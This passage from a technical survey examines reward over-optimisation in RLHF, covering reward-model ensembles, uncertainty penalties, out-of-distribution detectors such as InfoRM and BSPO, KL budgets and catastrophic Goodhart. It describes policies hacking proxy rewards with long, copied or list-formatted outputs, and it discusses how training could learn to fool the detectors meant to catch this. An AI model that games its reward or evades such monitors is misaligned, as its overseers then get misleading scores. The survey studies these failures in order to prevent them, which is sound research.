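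Coste and colleagues also measured the variance among the ensemble members while training policies on noisy labels. It grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. Maximising the mean had moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

Ensembles worked with most reasonable values of $\lambda$. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Ensembles of 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, almost as large as the policy, still did better than single models of that size.

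### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in the same year. They followed up Gleave and Irving's suspicion by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size had different random starting weights and learned from different samples of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them build some ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed.

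The experiments covered three tasks. The reward models for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue were trained on human preferences, and those for the third task scored summaries for consistency with their sources. A larger reward model trained on the same data provided the true score.

Pretraining the members differently made ensembles better. The following are the win rates against the supervised model in best-of-n on Reddit summaries, using the mean of five 3-billion-parameter models.

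| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds only | 87.3% |
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |

In the best-of-n runs, when one reward model picked the best response, other models with the same pretraining also scored that response higher than models with different pretraining did. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, because members with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same responses, which hides their errors.

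The choice of scoring rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although conservative rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Ensembles helped little on the consistency task. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because a summary could score well with all the reward models simply by being very short.

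Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and their true scores sometimes fell while the proxy scores kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models, often with ensembles that shared their pretraining, and with the most diverse ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. Comparisons of the policies' answers by a separate language model, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more over-optimisation. The larger reward model had probably understated it because it was trained on the same preferences as the proxies.

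The researchers also looked for specific hacks that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data were in list format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nowhere near as long as these. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post also doubled, a sign of heavier copying.
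- Policies trained for consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles did not stop models from exploiting length and list formatting because all the members rewarded both. The evidence is stronger for length than for lists, since optimising against any single member produced much longer summaries, but only three of the five raised the share of outputs formatted as lists to about 50 per cent. The ensemble in these tests averaged its members' scores, so a more conservative rule might have done better on lists.

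### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models but do not fully prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning on their own. Their results differ on how much over-optimisation remains, largely because their setups led the reward models to learn different kinds of error.

Coste and colleagues added random errors to the labels. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern that would lead every member to the same wrong rule. The members fitted the noise differently, and from the start of training the variance among them was much higher with noisy labels. Human preferences also contain systematic errors. If annotators tend to favour longer summaries, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to overrate length, regardless of the ensemble's size. Random errors resemble response B in the example, and systematic errors resemble response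 C.

The studies also measured different things. Coste and colleagues relied on the gold score, but their gold model was trained on human preferences. If those preferences favoured long answers or lists, the model could have given a higher score to a policy that overused them. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists and measured lengths directly, so they could detect hacks that a reward model might have scored highly.

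A smaller difference between the studies is how much they optimised their policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues usually stopped after 3,000 steps. A policy that has not converged may not yet exploit all the errors in its reward.

Members with different pretraining can still make the same mistakes because all five language models learned from the same text, and all the reward models for a task learned from the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues also cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. A strongly optimised policy can move into a region where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

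### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five full reward models needs five times the memory and computation of one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) is one of several papers that reduce this cost with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it,

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. The corrections often contain less than 1 per cent as many parameters as the original model, so several of them can share one copy of $W$.

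The drawback is that the members become even more alike. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor estimates of uncertainty, so they added a training term that encourages the members to differ. The term uses the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the members' stacked $A$ matrices, divided by the Frobenius norm of the stack. For two members with one row each, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular and equally long.

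Zhai and colleagues had a specific reason for adding a disagreement penalty to the usual KL penalty. If the policy happens to produce a strange, low-quality response without having made it more likely than the reference did, the KL term for that response is zero or even negative. A reward model that overrates it will then reinforce it unopposed. They trained the policy on

$$r(x,y) - \beta_2\big(u(x,y) - \bar u\big),$$

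where $u$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores and $\bar u$ is its average over all the responses seen so far. They applied the KL penalty separately.

They reported that this mitigated over-optimisation and improved gold scores in summarisation and question answering. In the summarisation experiments, however, all the training labels came from the gold model. The ensemble members therefore had no systematic human errors to share, so these experiments cannot settle the disagreement between Coste and Eisenstein.

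Weight averaging reduces the compute needed further. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Averaging works because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are usually linearly connected, meaning that performance stays good along the straight line between their weights. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. In summarisation, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

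The averaged model returns only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The method also relies on shared pretraining, which rules out the more diverse ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Averaging is better understood as a way to make the reward model more reliable than to detect where it is wrong.

### Distributional reward models and pessimistic scores

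A distributional reward model returns a probability distribution over the possible scores of a response. An ensemble provides a crude version: with five members, each member's score has a probability of one-fifth. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) instead estimates the uncertainty in a single model's weights. It fits a normal distribution to the LoRA weights around their trained values, which gives a mean and variance for each score. One can also do this for every member of an ensemble and penalise the combined uncertainty.

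These distributions can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so collecting more comparisons reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the judgements themselves, such as disagreement among annotators about a joke, and more data does not remove it. *RewardUQ* notes that models trained to output a mean and a variance for each reward capture the aleatoric kind. A penalty on that variance would discourage responses that annotators disagree about, even familiar ones, and might miss an unfamiliar response for which the model predicts a high score with low variance.

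Training the policy requires reducing the distribution of scores to a single number to maximise. If the distribution were correct, the mean would be the natural choice, since maximising it maximises the expected reward. The argument for using a lower number is that optimisation selects for responses where the distribution is wrong.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a number by imagining an adversary. The reward model gives a distribution $p$, and the adversary replaces it with a distribution $Q$ that has a lower average reward but pays $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from $p$. The pessimistic score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

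$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The proof resembles the one for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let $Q^*(r)$ be proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low scores. The expression in braces then equals

$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

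and its first term vanishes when $Q = Q^*$.

Three of the earlier rules are special cases. The score approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary is penalised more heavily for changing the distribution, and it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the penalty disappears. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

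The scores of response B, four near 1 and one of 9, are far from normally distributed. The variance penalty is then a poor approximation unless $\beta$ is large:

| $\beta$ | $\lambda = 1/2\beta$ | Exact pessimistic score of B | Variance-penalised score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.21 | −2.53 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.94 | −48.68 |

B's exact score never falls below 0.8, the lowest score from any of the five models. Its variance-penalised score falls far below that, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models' scores could justify this. At $\beta = 10$, both of B's scores are above A's 2.0, so B is still chosen when the pessimism is weak enough.

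Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers have no $\lambda$ to tune. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 used by Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50, compared with the 0.1 that had already kept disagreement low in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's coefficient and the policy's play different roles and need not be equal, and that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly estimated variances. A variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical relative error of 71 per cent, even when the scores are normally distributed.

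The paper also shows that the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty does not by itself imply pessimism. Averaging that interpretation's likelihood, $e^{r/\beta}$, over an uncertain reward gives the score $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is never below the mean reward. At $\beta = 1$, B would score 7.39, because its one-in-five chance of a 9 dominates the average of the exponentials. Lowering the reward for uncertain responses requires the separate assumption that their errors will tend to work against the developer.

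Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, but they list other recent methods that could supply or use a distribution of rewards. Dorka (2024) trains a model to predict the quantiles of the reward and optimises the lower ones. Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic. A different method, from Xu and colleagues (2026), sends uncertain cases to a stronger LLM judge.

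*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small networks on top of a frozen language model, LoRA ensembles, random removal of units from one model, and a Bayesian calculation from one model's features. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers tested the LoRA and random-removal methods only on models of up to 4 billion. Each method produced an interval for each response's score, and a comparison counted as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. Methods gained credit for confident correct rankings and lost credit for confident mistakes.

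The Bayesian calculation did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when both were trained on one of the three preference datasets. For two representative models, all four methods were fairly well calibrated, with predicted preference probabilities off by less than 0.1 on average and the intervals' bounds by less than 0.01. The combined score improved less and less as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They measured all this on a fixed benchmark and trained no policies, so the rankings may not hold for the responses an optimiser would find.

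The size and starting point of the language model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved considerably when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than methods that adjust the whole network. *RewardUQ* therefore recommends starting from an existing reward model, which most earlier work had not done. This advice may weaken ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation, an effect the benchmark could not measure. Every member would start with the same reward model's errors, and any that survived further training would not show up as disagreement.

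## Detecting outputs the reward model was not trained on (2023 onwards)

An ensemble detects unfamiliar responses indirectly, through disagreement among its members, and it misses those that every member overrates. Out-of-distribution detection compares a response directly with familiar examples, ideally the reward model's training data. If the response lies far from that data, its score is an extrapolation, and developers can subtract a penalty from the score, reject the response or flag it. They can also stop training when too many such responses appear.

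A KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which can differ greatly from distance from the reward model's training data. Suppose the reference policy includes a worked example in only one answer in 10,000, but annotators compared thousands of human-written answers that contained one. A policy that includes a worked example in half its answers, and changes nothing else, is 3.9 nats from the reference, even though the reward model was trained on plenty of such answers. Now suppose the reference policy writes 5 per cent of its answers in verse and the annotators never saw a poem. Raising that share to 10 per cent moves the policy only 0.02 nats from the reference, yet the reward model has no data on any of the poems. A KL penalty would therefore penalise the first change far more than the second.

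### Mahalanobis distance

Detectors usually compare responses by their features, the list of numbers that a network computes from a response before it produces a score. Straight-line distance between two such lists is a poor guide to familiarity, because some features vary more than others and many rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

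Here $s$ is the response's list of features, $\mu$ is the average list for a set of familiar responses, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between the response and the mean.

Take two features, length and detail, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the familiar responses longer answers are nearly always more detailed, with a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

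$$D^2 = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 1.8\,s_1 s_2}{0.19}.$$

| Response | Length | Detail | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Long and padded | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.12 | 6.71 |

The padded answer is nearer to the average in a straight line, but it breaks a pattern that almost all the familiar responses follow. If those responses are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance that an ordinary response lies at least that far out. With two features, the chance is $e^{-D^2/2}$, or 12 per cent for the detailed answer and about 2 in 10 billion for the padded one. A detector that flags anything with a chance below 1 per cent would use a cut-off of $D = 3.03$. The distance measures only how rare a response is, so an excellent answer that broke the pattern in the same way would get the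 same distance.

### Uncertainty from one reward model's last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used these features to estimate how wrong a single reward model's score might be. The last layer of a reward model multiplies the features $e$ by a list of weights $\phi$ and adds up the results, so $r = \phi^\top e$. The researchers argue that the features generalise well, because they come largely from pretraining on a huge amount of text, while the weights depend entirely on the preference data. They define the uncertainty as

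$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top.$$

The sum covers every chosen and rejected response in the preference data, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that the true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights $\phi^*$, and that the data confine these weights to a region $\|\phi^* - \phi\|_M \le b$ around the estimated ones. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the error in the score:

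$$|(\phi^* - \phi)^\top e| \;\le\; \|\phi^* - \phi\|_M \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e} \;\le\; U.$$

The full theorem adds a constant to this bound and assumes an infinitely wide network. It doesn't give a usable value of $b$, so the researchers chose one by trying several.

$U$ is closely related to Mahalanobis distance, but it also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 responses with two uncorrelated features, which have mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01. If we ignore $\lambda$, $M$ has 1,000 and 10 on its diagonal. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $0.03b$ and a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $0.32b$ and a distance of 10. A hundred times as much data would divide both uncertainties by ten but leave the distances unchanged.

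The formula can overstate how much the data reveal, because comparisons contain information only about differences between responses, while $M$ counts each response separately. If annotators compared French answers only with French ones and English answers only with English ones, both languages would count as familiar under $M$, but the comparisons would contain no evidence on whether to reward a switch from English to French.

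Zhang and colleagues first tested $U$ only as a signal. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on dialogue and Reddit summaries against a proxy of the same size, with no KL penalty, and measured the true score with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On both tasks, $U$ rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. The variance among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, an ensemble of roughly comparable total size, tracked the gap less closely and did not rise steadily on summaries. This is evidence that average uncertainty can help detect over-optimisation during a run, but it is weaker evidence about individual responses, because anything that grows with the number of training steps would also correlate with the gap.

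They then used $U$ to change the reward, in two ways. The simpler one subtracts a penalty from each response according to its own uncertainty, as the variance rule for ensembles does. The other, called AdvPO, assumes the worst weights in the region for the policy as a whole. Let $g$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of a set of reference answers, such as the answers that annotators preferred. The worst case lowers the policy's average advantage over those answers by

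$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

When two responses depart from the reference answers in opposite directions, their shifts cancel out in $g$. The size of the average shift is never larger than the average size of the individual shifts, so AdvPO is milder than a method that penalises each shift separately.

With the gold model as the true score, ordinary PPO over-optimised on both tasks, while AdvPO kept the gold score high. AdvPO's policy also stayed close to the reference in KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from moving less. A second experiment used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people settled the pairs where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie.

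| Comparison | Dialogue, wins and losses (%) | Summaries, wins and losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response against PPO | 33.5 and 27.0 | 50 and 30 |
| Penalty on each response against ensemble penalty | 39.5 and 31.0 | 64 and 26 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 and 20.0 | 75 and 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 and 25.0 | 55 and 39 |

The samples were small, with 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts. In dialogue, the simple penalty won 67 comparisons against PPO and lost 54, a lead that could easily be chance. On summaries, AdvPO led PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also had the reference answers, which suggests that the reference answers account for much of the gain. The researchers also chose the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which may already have been over-optimised, while for AdvPO they avoided checkpoints where uncertainty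 kept rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from using the detector to decide when to stop.

### InfoRM and its outlier proportion

A reward model's features contain a great deal that has nothing to do with preference, which can make harmless responses look unusual. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, therefore compressed the features before measuring distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns each response into 128 or 256 numbers. For each number it computes a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, draws a random value from that normal distribution, and calculates the reward from the values drawn. The training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a small multiple of

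$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + \tau^2 - 1 - \log \tau^2\right)$$

for each number, which is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. A number that ignores the response can keep $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ and costs nothing. One with $m = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$ costs 2.3 nats, or 0.23 in the loss at the weight of 0.1 that worked best. Keeping information about a response is thus worthwhile only if it improves the prediction of preferences by more than it costs. Researchers call this an information bottleneck.

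Miao and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance in this compressed space from the supervised model's responses, rather than from the reward model's training data. Their detector therefore measures departure from the reference policy, using features instead of token probabilities. They justify it as a form of pessimism about the reward, with a proof that assumes the preference data came from the supervised model. Their main experiments do not meet this assumption, because they trained the supervised model on conversations people had shared from ChatGPT and the reward model on comparisons published by Anthropic.

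To summarise a batch, the researchers calculate the Mahalanobis outlier proportion (MOP), the share of responses so far from the mean that the chi-squared distribution gives a distance at least that large a chance below 1 per cent. With 128 numbers per response, ordinary responses lie about 11.3 from the mean and the cut-off is about 13.0. MOP should theoretically be 1 per cent when nothing is wrong, but the real false-alarm rate may differ for two reasons. The researchers discard extreme supervised responses to make the distribution look more normal, which shrinks the estimated covariance and would push more ordinary responses over the cut-off. They also apply a mapping that helps hacked responses stand out.

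The detector's ability to signal hacking was tested on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. Hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones, but the two groups' straight-line distances overlapped heavily. During training against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The results are plots of distances, with no detection rate or measured false-alarm rate. They cover only kinds of hacking that a reader would easily spot, and GPT-4's labels could be wrong.

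Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking. Zhang and colleagues' method relies on such features, but the two results may not conflict. Zhang and colleagues tracked uncertainty over a whole training run, while Miao and colleagues looked at individual responses in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. A signal can be too noisy to classify single responses but still be informative when averaged.

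Miao and colleagues subtracted the distance $D$, multiplied by $\gamma$, from the reward during training, with $\gamma = 0.1$ in the best configuration. The figures below give the policy's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, when GPT-4 compared it with policies trained on the same InfoRM reward. Each range covers the four language models.

| Test prompts | Against no penalty | Against a KL penalty |
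|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 3 to 12 | 34 to 46 |
| AlpacaFarm, general instructions | 1 to 13 | 22 to 39 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 15 to 26 | 4 to 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 18 to 25 | 4 to 12 |

On the two safety sets, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking, the distance penalty helped considerably but was only slightly better than a KL penalty. On the other two, where InfoRM had already removed the visible hacking, the distance penalty added little, while the KL penalty did substantial harm. The distance penalty's main benefit thus seems to be that it restricts the policy less when there is little hacking to prevent. The KL penalty was a strong baseline, because the researchers tuned its coefficient over eight values from 0.0001 to 1.

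The compressed reward model, InfoRM, still needed a penalty. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the Qwen policy trained on InfoRM without a penalty lost to one trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, by 37.8 per cent to 29.7. With the distance penalty, InfoRM beat that baseline and ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. However, the ensembles apparently ran without a KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles need a small one. GPT-4 judged the InfoRM comparisons because the experiments had no gold score.

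### Keeping the policy where the data support the score

Subtracting a distance from every reward also lowers the scores of somewhat unusual responses that the reward model rates correctly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tries to avoid this by penalising only what falls outside the data. Its method, BSPO, works token by token. The researchers train the reward model to predict both the preferences and the next token in the preference data. A token $a$ is supported after the text $s$ if the reward model gives it a probability $p(a \mid s)$ above zero. Since a language model almost never outputs an exact zero, any implementation needs a small cut-off.

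BSPO changes the value function, the estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if the policy adds token $a$ to text $s$. For a supported token, training updates the estimate in the usual way, from the reward and the estimated value of the next token. For an unsupported one it sets

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\min} = \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. This is the worst total that any response could receive, so PPO learns to avoid the token. Suppose one token leads to a proxy score of 6 and another to a score of 1, and only the second is supported. The first gets the minimum value, and the second keeps its 1 provided that the policy uses only supported tokens afterwards. A KL penalty would instead adjust both according to how far their probabilities had moved from the reference.

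The paper proves that repeated exact updates improve the policy until it has the highest proxy score of any policy that uses only supported tokens. The theorem gives no protection from the proxy's errors inside the supported region.

The researchers first checked whether the proxy was more accurate on supported responses. They collected responses from throughout reinforcement learning, paired each with the initial model's answer to the same prompt, and tested whether the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the same one. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91 per cent of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, and on 58.10 per cent of those with unsupported responses, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of the difference may arise because the later policy had found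 more of the proxy's errors of every kind.

The training experiments used proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The baselines were PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues, and ensembles of four reward models that used either the minimum or a variance penalty. Most of the baselines over-optimised. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three proxies and finished highest. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO and rose sharply in the runs that over-optimised.

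In the most informative comparison, with KL penalties of several strengths, BSPO's gold score was still improving at KL divergences beyond those at which the KL-penalised policies' scores had begun to fall. Gao and colleagues had found that changing the strength of a KL penalty left the policy on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. BSPO moved it to a better curve, which supports the idea that the direction in which a policy moves matters as well as the distance. The result comes from a gold model that gives consistent labels, and the researchers caution that human preferences vary more. They also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer.

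A detector can also determine where a KL penalty applies. GARDO, a December 2025 method for image generators, applies the penalty only to images whose rewards are uncertain. The policy can then move further from the reference where the reward looks dependable.

### False alarms and missed errors

All these methods assume that unfamiliar responses are the ones with wrong scores. The accuracy figures for BSPO allow a rough check. Suppose a pair is flagged as wrongly ranked whenever it lacks support. The proxy had ranked 58 per cent of the flagged pairs correctly and 24 per cent of the unflagged pairs wrongly. If half of all pairs were flagged, the detector would have caught 63 per cent of the ranking errors and flagged 43 per cent of the correct rankings. Support is therefore informative about groups of responses but a poor test of any single one. A wrong ranking can be a near tie, so these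 figures may understate how well the detector catches large errors.

False alarms accumulate when a method checks every token. If a good answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of an alarm at each token, independently, an answer of 300 tokens has a 26 per cent chance of at least one. Correct answers often contain rare names, technical terms or unusual code, which may trigger these alarms. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a set of unfamiliar responses that people judge to be good, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues tested their detectors on one. Average win rates can hide the harm from false alarms, because few answers are both excellent and unusual.

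Missed errors are harder to fix, since many wrong scores come from the data. For example, a sentence that names Sydney as the capital of Australia contains only ordinary tokens in an ordinary order. Similarly, the preference data in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments already contained some lists, so each list would have looked familiar even after training had made lists far more common. A detector that examines responses one at a time would miss this shift, though a measure based on the policy's average features, as in AdvPO, could in principle detect it. According to its paper, BSPO does not address preferences that the reward model learned wrongly.

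Adding a detector to the reward also gives the policy something new to exploit. With Miao and colleagues' penalty at $\gamma = 0.1$, moving from a distance of 11.3 to 20 increases the penalty by 0.87 points, so the policy still gains if the reward model overestimates the response's score by more than that. Training can also find bad responses with ordinary features, which incur no extra penalty. A low detector reading is poor evidence of success, because training has directly lowered it. This applies to the low MOP of policies trained with the distance penalty, the stable uncertainty under AdvPO and the small number of unsupported tokens under BSPO. The gold scores for AdvPO and BSPO are better evidence, since neither method trained on them. Those experiments show that the penalties remained effective under the amount of optimisation applied, but the researchers did not try to train a policy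 to fool the detector.

Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping the detector out of the reward and using it only to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and an ordinary reward model, using MOP from InfoRM as the signal. On both test sets, the policy they stopped early had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. The policy got no reward for lowering MOP, so a rise in MOP remained a more independent warning, though it still depends on hacked responses looking unusual.

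## Why a small KL divergence can still allow large errors (2024)

A KL penalty or a cap on total KL divergence (a KL budget) works well for common behaviour but much less so for rare behaviour. Two papers from 2024 examined the consequences, one for rare and extreme errors in the reward and the other for a reference policy that imperfectly imitates the people it learned from.

### What a KL budget allows

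Choose one behaviour, such as inventing a citation, and sort all possible responses by whether they contain it. Suppose the reference policy produces the behaviour with probability $q$ and the optimised policy with probability $p$. Grouping responses can never increase a KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

A policy reaches this minimum if it multiplies the probabilities of all responses containing the behaviour by one factor and the probabilities of all other responses by another. With a budget of $K$ nats, the highest possible $p$ is therefore the value that makes the expression equal to $K$, or 100 per cent if $K$ is at least $\log(1/q)$.

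| Probability under the reference | Highest probability at 0.01 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 5.9% | 52% |

The 10-nat budget that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful stories would let a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model appear in three-quarters of responses. Rarity gives so little protection because the KL divergence depends on the reference probability $q$ only through its logarithm. To keep a behaviour below 1 per cent with a budget of 1 nat, the reference model would have to give it a probability of about $10^{-46}$. A finite budget completely excludes only behaviour to which the reference model assigns exactly zero probability, which language models almost never do.

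The table shows the worst case, which a policy moves towards only if the behaviour earns enough reward. Very small KL budgets also give some protection. If the true score always lies between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of $K$ nats can lower its average by at most $\sqrt{2K}$. This limit is 0.14 at 0.01 nats, but at 1 nat it is 1.41, which rules out little on a scale 2 points wide.

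A KL budget also does little to stop a policy from abandoning good behaviour, because dropping a response entirely adds little divergence unless the response was very common under the reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses how this can happen during training, even with exact gradients. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the highest possible reward, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially.

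### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee for small budgets assumed that scores have a limit, but a reward model's scores usually have none. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty can then fail completely. Whether it does depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference scores above $t$. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if

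$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

which means that $\bar F(t)$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while financial returns are a well-known example of heavy tails.

For a heavy-tailed score, Kwa and colleagues proved that some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, multiplying the probability of all those responses by the same factor. Since each of them scores more than $t$, they add at least $c$ to the average. By the two-outcome formula, the divergence is at most about

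$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The gain remains at least about $c$, which can be any number.

Suppose that a response from the reference scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for every $t$ above 1. Only one response in 100 million then scores above 10,000. Raising that to one in 1,000 takes a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats and adds about 20 to the average score, because responses that score above 10,000 average 20,000. A higher threshold gives a larger gain for less divergence. The last column shows the most that the same divergence could gain if the scores were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, using the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ that Aouad and colleagues derived.

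| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, reference | Probability, new policy | KL (nats) | Gain in average score | Largest gain with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.01 | 20 | $0.145\sigma$ |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.00002 | 200 | $0.007\sigma$ |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 0.00000003 | 2,000 | $0.0003\sigma$ |

The result carries over to language models because a reward model scores only the finished text, and a policy can produce any distribution over texts by choosing suitable token probabilities. If the true score is light-tailed, its gain over the reference policy shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. The proxy score can then rise without limit while the true score ends up no higher than it began. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem doesn't show that the true score falls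 below the reference policy's.

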